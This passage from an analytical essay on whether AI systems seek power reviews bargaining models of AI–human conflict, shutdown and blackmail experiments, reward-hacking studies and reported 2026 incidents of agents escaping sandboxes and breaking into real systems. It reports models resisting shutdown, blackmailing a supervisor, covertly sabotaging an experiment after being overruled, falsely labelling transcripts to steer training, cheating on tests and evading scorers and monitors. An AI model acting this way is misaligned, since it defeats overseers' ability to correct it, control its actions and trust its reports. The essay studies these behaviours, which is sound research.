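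To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They also suggest that people could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. In the earlier bargaining example, increasing the AI's losses from fighting by 0.2, to 0.3, would reduce the value of a fight to the AI from 0.3 to 0.1. That would make a settlement easier to reach, provided the AI believed the threat.

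### When AI no longer needs people

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they still could even if AI were better at every task. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. This would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. An AI that was short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for more valuable work.

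Whether an AI does better by taking control than by cooperating depends on which resource is scarce. If the AI is short of energy, and people use more energy than it would need to do the same work, it has a reason to take their energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in that case. It would also fail with an AI so powerful that it had nothing to gain from trade and nothing to fear from conflict.

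Mohseni calculates how much people could get from an AI that doesn't care about them. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. The AI will give up at most 1 − θ of all resources for their cooperation. Suppose people need 20 per cent of resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and can do their work with that share. If the AI can produce 70 per cent of its full output alone, it would give up to 30 per cent of resources, so a deal could benefit both. If it can produce 90 per cent alone, it would give up no more than 10 per cent, which isn't enough. Making the AI more capable without changing θ doesn't change the largest share it would give up, because its output alone and its output with people increase in the same proportion.

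The AI may offer people less than the most it would concede. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, people get only enough to keep them working, or what they would have after a conflict, if that is more. They can get a better deal by threatening to do damage. In the example where the AI can produce 90 per cent of its output alone, a credible threat to destroy 15 per cent of its potential output raises the most it would concede from 10 to 25 per cent of resources. But if AI keeps becoming more productive and people can't do correspondingly more damage, the threat will matter less and less.

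Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable, but the model doesn't show how quickly this might happen. It also tests whether people end up better off than before AI, not whether AI attacks them. Mohseni discusses Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and accepts that people might lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything they had. But even without a war, an AI could leave people worse off by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

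### Compromise among many powers

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks compromise is more likely than violent takeover, even if AI systems don't share human values. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour, build wealth legally and buy a huge number of them. If it tried to seize everything, it would have to fight people and any other AIs that stood to lose. The commenter expects wars, if they happen, to set one group of people and AIs against another, rather than all AIs against all people. People already live among others with different values, and most don't try to conquer everyone else.

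The threshold gives this argument some support. Suppose nine AIs and humanity are equally powerful and each holds a tenth of all resources. An AI that fights all the others with a 10 per cent chance of winning everything would get a tenth on average, the same as under peace. Peace is then better for the AI if fighting uses up or destroys anything it values, or if it values extra resources less the more it has.

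Alliances make attacks more attractive. If five AIs join forces to take everything from the other five powers, each would double its share by winning, so they attack if their chance of success is above 50 per cent. If all nine AIs combine against humanity, each gains only a ninth of humanity's tenth, so they need a chance above 90 per cent. The AIs have less to gain from attacking only humanity, but people may also be much easier to defeat. The commenter adds that as takeover becomes easier, its benefits over compromise may also fall.

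Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are less confident about the comparison with human conflicts. States deter one another partly because each can do the other serious damage, and humanity might not be able to deter a vastly more powerful AI. A reader of Goldstein's online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* made a similar objection, comparing humanity to ants hoping to negotiate with people.

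Cappelen and colleagues give a simple model in which having many AIs is safer than having one. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 30 per cent chance of sharing human values. If there is only one, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, humanity survives, and about 30 per cent of resources go to the AIs that share its values. People who dislike risk would prefer this to a 30 per cent chance of getting everything. But the model assumes that the AIs bargain, which is the point in dispute. The other AIs might fight, or might find it easy to destroy humanity even if the AIs that share its values survived. Those AIs might also be less capable and so get a smaller share.

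How people treat AI systems could also affect the result. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that self-preservation and power-seeking are more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their work and frustrate their goals. In the formula, such treatment lowers C, so even an AI with modest ambitions might try to take control despite a low chance of success.

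Peaceful competition could still end with people losing control. Another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay imagined AI systems that persuade people to worship them, or that lobby for a law letting their factories release enough heat to boil the oceans. The commenter who expected compromise conceded that the argument does not cover people lawfully and voluntarily handing control to AI systems over time.

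## Experiments on language models

The bargaining models show how much an AI system must value control, and how good its chances of success must be, for resisting people to be a better choice than cooperating, but they don't show what real systems value. Researchers have tried to find out by experimenting on language models, often by giving a model a task, telling it that it will soon be shut down, and counting how often it interferes with the shutdown.

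### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of the research group Palisade, ran the most comprehensive of these tests. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, fetching them one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that fetching the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

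The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction told the model to comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

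The initial rates were high, as we would expect from the coffee robot example, because the models had an unfinished task and no instruction that counted against finishing it. One sentence from the user was nearly always enough to stop o3 and GPT-5 from resisting.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes in each of five conditions:

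| Condition | Episodes in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

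OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in tests of 500 episodes.

Gemini complied immediately in 7 per cent of episodes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted the rest as failures, but in these Gemini often just tried to save its results or submit its answers early, rather than sabotage the shutdown. The perfect scores came from 1,000 episodes without a failure, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for that wording in that test. Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording didn't remove the resistance completely, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them.

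### Survival, the task or confusion

We would expect a model with survival as a final goal to resist most when shutdown meant deletion, and to keep resisting after finishing its task. Gemini did neither, and its resistance stopped once the task was done, as we would expect of a model that resists for the sake of its task and as LeCun expected of the coffee robot.

Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that the task explains its behavior. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least to avoid losing its progress.

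Confusion also played a part. In 33 per cent of failures without the advance instruction, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. With the instruction, there were far fewer failures, but 89 per cent of them included this suspicion. As a share of all episodes, failures without the suspicion fell from about 62 to 2 per cent, while failures with it fell only from about 31 to 14 per cent. The instruction therefore removed nearly all the resistance from episodes in which Gemini took the notice at face value. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually caused its behaviour.

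One reader of the post objected that the advance instruction was clear enough. If someone gives you a maths quiz and tells you to let go of your pen if anybody tries to take it, you don't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that the test was more like an escape room, because the maths was trivial and the notice was dramatic, so the model could reasonably think the notice was the real challenge.

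Another reader thought the experiment missed the point of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a drive to survive. One of the researchers replied that a model might resist shutdown because it would stop the model's current task, or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the results gave no evidence of a general tendency. The reader answered that none was needed, because a model could work out in each session that staying on would help with its current task.

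The reader seems right about the theory, since Omohundro's chess robot protects itself only because its goal is to play chess. These tests therefore support the pursuit claim for a few models on one kind of task, with a prompt that doesn't ask them to accept shutdown. But the researcher's distinction between goals from the prompt and goals from training matters for forecasting. Users can limit a goal in the prompt that sets it, whereas a goal from training might override their instructions. The reader doubted that users could list every harmful shortcut in advance. A third participant suggested training a goal into a model and then testing whether it resists shutdown. One of the researchers expected this to produce more resistance than a task set in the prompt.

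Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown in the maths test caused no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that persisted after an instruction came from one of the thirteen models. He regards the results for the other twelve as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models a harmful way to avoid being shut down. In the case Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. Models from other companies also took harmful actions in similar scenarios.

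The essay *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* discusses two findings that are harder to explain by attachment to a task. Some models used blackmail when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, and some continued despite explicit warnings in the prompt.

These findings may show the model acting out a story rather than trying to survive. The scenario gives the model a threat and compromising information about the person behind it, as the opening of a thriller might. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical account of Anthropic's work, that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AI systems in such stories tend to do. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so it had learned little about how to behave as an agent with tools, and they think it fell back on what it had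 learned from human writing. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it also misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

They tested this explanation by changing the training data. Across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, worked equally well. In another experiment, training on both documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail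 rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

This training changed the model's behaviour even though avoiding shutdown remained just as useful for its task. That makes it hard to treat 96 per cent as an estimate of how often capable agents in general would resist replacement. The success of the advice examples also supports Thorstad's suggestion that training can teach lessons that carry over to new situations.

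Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios much like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. A score of zero may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations.

### Sabotage and false labels in 2026

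In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. In one scenario, an AI agent working on a research project has objected that a planned experiment would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project lead has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, though many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

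These rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. Eleven out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 34 and 74 per cent, and none out of 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 16 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also searched deliberately for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted this one while testing it on particular models, so they warn against using the results to rank models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that suspicion of a test caused the sabotage.

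Another of their experiments comes closer to testing goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found the most support for. They asked models to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, a Claude model had refused on ethical grounds to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They also told the models in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way.

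Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label "compliant" in 74.4 per cent of its answers. When told instead that developers would train models against behaviour labelled "compliant", it gave that label in 3.3 per cent. For Claude Mythos Preview, the same change reduced the rate from 85.6 to 16.7 per cent. The transcripts were identical in both conditions, so the expected effect on later models must have influenced the labels.

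This is instrumental behaviour, since the models gave false answers to influence what developers would train other models to do. It also gave them some influence over a decision that was people's to make. But they used it to defend moral views that their developer had largely encouraged, and nothing in the test threatened their own operation. Models from other companies gave false labels in 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of answers under the original prompt. That doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose issues that Claude models tend to care about. A stricter definition of "compliant" cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model then declined to give a label at all.

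### Does more training raise the rate?

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained directly by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. This is the right question, but comparing finished models is a poor way to isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also differ in data, size and developer.

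In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead compared four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They measured how much each version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training.

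A capable model might recognise a statement about the grader in its prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned from these that the grader preferred a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the behaviour, the measure is

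Gap = R(grader wants *f*, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants *f*, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model does *f*. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 1, one that always sides with the leadership has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to complete its task. The early version of o3 broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

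Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, though the trend was weak or mixed in two of the four main tests. The strength of their response to other conflicts, such as those between users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. We would expect it to increase too if later versions were simply better at learning from the documents.

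This is good evidence that further optimisation can make a model care more about what earns reward, at least in one training run. But when the late version had learned that honesty was rewarded, it broke its promise less often than the early version did, so the result is not evidence that optimisation makes a model dishonest regardless of what the grader rewards. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Either kind of model might eventually have a reason to seek power, perhaps to control the grading, but these tests gave the model no chance to do so.

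Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their better data lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that the models' behaviour kept improving during it. That training included environments designed to teach safe behaviour, which the o3 run lacked.

### Cheating that agents copy

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and an agent that couldn't finish honestly could report the problem instead.

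Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of the 68 agents that worked alone but saw this sentence cheated, compared with four of the 68 agents in teams that did not see it.

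Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Other models also copied cheats. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent after one accepted example. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents may copy the cheat because the word "accepted" works as permission, or because the example shows them how to pass. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the first explanation. But that rate is still high, which suggests that having a working example also matters. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated.

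Vaid also put a single cheating agent into networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but it stayed at 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

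Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, observed a cheat spreading through the agents' shared library. According to tbreak, the agents in one run solved 37 problems honestly before the cheat helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents pushed back, for example by checking false proofs or warning others, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

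The spread of cheating is emergent, since it arose from interaction between agents and, in Vaid's experiments, went against their instructions. It isn't power-seeking, because an agent that cheats on one test doesn't gain resources, control over others or protection from shutdown. The agents also aren't competing as they do in the data-centre game, since one agent's success doesn't leave the others worse off.

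The experiments matter for power-seeking because they show another way a behaviour can become common. In Hendrycks's argument, influence-seeking spreads because systems with that trait multiply faster than others. Copying can spread a behaviour within a few rounds without any system multiplying, and tests of one agent at a time could miss this spread. Agents might copy a teammate that took more access than it needed, as they copied cheating, but Vaid's tasks gave them no chance to.

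### Why cheating rates differ so much

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates of cheating for current models across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 was at 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8 per cent.

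Developers optimise all these models heavily, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are two of the strongest models available but are not among the worst, as we would expect them to be if optimisation as such led to cheating. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that when training rewards a model for getting past a check, the model may learn to do that and skip the work. On this view, how often a model cheats depends on which checks its developers use and how easy those checks are to fool.

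The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 per cent for Grok on CheatBench, a separate measure from the Center for AI Safety. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes a test earlier in the year in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts. A low rate might mean that developers have taught a model to be honest, or only that they have trained it on situations like those in the test.

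Experiments that change one part of training can separate these influences better than a ranking can. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The model then cheated successfully 78 per cent of the time on tasks where cheating did serious harm, up from 28 per cent, although the tasks were artificial and similar in structure.

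Anthropic researchers found that learning to cheat can lead a model to worse behaviour, depending on how training presents the cheating. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how they gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research, which it had not been trained to do. In one sample of its reasoning, it decided to hide a harmful goal because revealing it would lead to shutdown, which is the kind of instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

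The model showed far less of this wider misbehaviour when training prompts described cheating as allowed. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the misbehaviour worse. Training rewarded cheating in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the deception and sabotage. The researchers theorize that a model learns to break other rules when it learns to cheat against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. After ordinary training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when writing code.

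## Deployed systems and estimates of the overall probability

In the experiments on language models, researchers created the temptation. But in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers without anyone intending it. The worst cases happened while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability with the usual safeguards reduced, so they are not representative of ordinary use.

### Agents that broke into real systems

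In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

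Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective", as OpenAI puts it. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since the agents' original goal was only to pass a test and no one had given them a goal of gaining access.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) shows that the share of agents that joined the attack depends greatly on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is at most 3.5 per cent of all the agents but 58 per cent of those on the board. Of 533 agents already using the board before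 the attack, more than 90 per cent joined.

The AI systems were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had already obtained the answers by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to check their methods. Some also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people.

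Some agents risked wrecking their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with survival as a final goal. But many had little to lose, because recruiters looked for volunteers that were nearly out of budget or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Other agents read the board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

The agents also recovered from a correction that wasn't aimed at them. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service that agents had been using as a message board, which erased the messages. The people in charge of the repair hadn't known about the board. Within days, agents in new test runs had set up another one and regained internet access. An internal team had noticed agents using the first board in late May, but OpenAI didn't uncover the full extent of the activity until a security alert on 19 July, about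 a week after the main break-in.

Anthropic searched its own records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, the prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

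The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. To complete its exercise, it set out to publish a software package, which required an email account. It thought it needed a phone number to open the account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email service and published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The exercise had nothing to do with money, but the model looked for money as soon as having it would have helped complete the exercise.

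Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in any of the four cases. It acknowledges that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its tests before release.

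### How often, and how developers found out

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A wider search of 481 million transcripts, including many from training, found only those three incidents and one more, across seven runs in total, or about one run in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the kind of situation Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

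None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. Two of them are low partly because an agent rarely has a broken task, an open connection and reduced safeguards all at once. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

Other incidents have been reported, but they don't give a better estimate of the rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers'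 agents, including faked results as well as escapes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents separately for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was, which is more informative than a total.

Training probably contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run used to produce the main model in the attack. Anthropic tested this directly by training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models misbehaved to that degree. This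 is good evidence that rewarding shortcuts can produce power-seeking as a means to a high score, but we can't tell from it how much of the behaviour in the real incidents had this cause.

### Weak agents and good behaviour

Anthropic judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models' misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). In August 2026, it raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

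METR reviewed that judgement in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

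If the risk is low because current models have limited ability, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how stronger models will behave, since an agent may hold back only until its chance of success passes its takeover threshold.

A clean record is useful evidence that a model is safe only if a dangerous model would probably have given itself away. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would take control if it could. If such a model would wait for a better opportunity, it would behave as well as a harmless one, and a year without incident would leave our estimate at 20 per cent. If it would have had an even chance of giving itself away during the year, the clean record would lower our estimate to about 11 per cent.

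The models in the 2026 incidents acted impatiently, taking large risks for a test score and leaving plenty of evidence, which suggests that models like these would often give themselves away. This is some reassurance about current systems, but less about systems that are better at recognising when someone is watching. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that Anthropic's risk report considers it possible that models already recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

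A model might instead hold back because it has no wish for control, as Thorstad says of most people. But while the model is weak, both explanations predict the same record. Models may not stay weak for long. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

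### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy | 65% |
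| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, such as $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
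| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six figures multiply to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The fourth premise is the most directly about power-seeking. If the other five probabilities are held fixed, the total is about 0.079 times the probability assigned to the fourth. Lowering that probability from 65 to 25 per cent reduces the total to 2 per cent, and lowering it to 5 per cent reduces the total to 0.4 per cent. Raising it to 100 per cent increases the total to only 7.9 per cent. But the third premise also depends on how readily AI systems seek power, and if both premises were certain, the total would be about 20 per cent.

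The fourth premise can be true even if only some deployed systems seek power. If a million agents each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of seeking power, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. So the premise doesn't depend on the pursuit claim, which is about most capable agents. But the premise also requires enormous damage, and the incidents of 2026 caused nowhere near $1 trillion of it.

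Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises look much more likely. If we treat them as certain and keep the probabilities of the other four unchanged, the overall probability is 9.9 per cent. This calculation may be too simple, because if systems arrive sooner, there is less time to make them safe, which could raise the probabilities of the later premises too.

### Objections to multiplying

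Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose two premises each seem 50 per cent likely on their own, but the second is 90 per cent likely if the first is true. The chance that both are true is 45 per cent, whereas multiplying the two standalone probabilities would give 25 per cent.

Some critics think the chain makes catastrophe look too unlikely even when people remember this. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the chain treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when we should ask how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has a similar complaint, and put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 above 77 per cent. A long list of requirements makes the outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is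 disaster or safety. For example, if a safe future requires six things to go right, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of reaching it is only 26 per cent.

The arithmetic can also fail in practice. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave the last three of Carlsmith's premises probabilities of 25, 5 and 40 per cent, which multiply to 0.5 per cent. But they gave all six premises together 1 per cent, even though six premises can't be more likely to hold than three of them. One possible reason is that a group's typical answers to separate questions needn't multiply to its typical answer to the combined question.

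Thorstad objects to the figures for the third and fourth premises. He thinks the usual arguments for them show only that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to disempower anyone. To cause a catastrophe, a system must care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern. Carlsmith's third premise partly avoids the objection because it covers only systems that would seek power, not every system with flawed goals. But Thorstad is right that examples of small flaws can't justify giving it a probability of 40 per cent.

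### Extinction, takeover and loss of control

A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's work, warned that defining the risk more narrowly can lower an estimate. For example, if a dictator used obedient AI to seize power permanently, that might be an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't count towards Carlsmith's 5 per cent.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the probability of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). He also judged current models to be low-risk, so most of the risk he estimated must come from systems that developers have not yet released or built.

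Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, but didn't give a probability. Forbes Australia reported the remark in *"Sock puppets"*, its account of that year's Hinton Lectures. People might survive a takeover. If, for example, takeover had a 20 per cent chance and led to extinction half the time, it would add 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Power-seeking is a broader category than takeover because it includes failed attempts, which might be most of them.

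In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The typical superforecaster put it at about 2 per cent, and the typical specialist at 12 per cent. Such a catastrophe could happen without any AI seeking power, for instance if people used AI to make a weapon.

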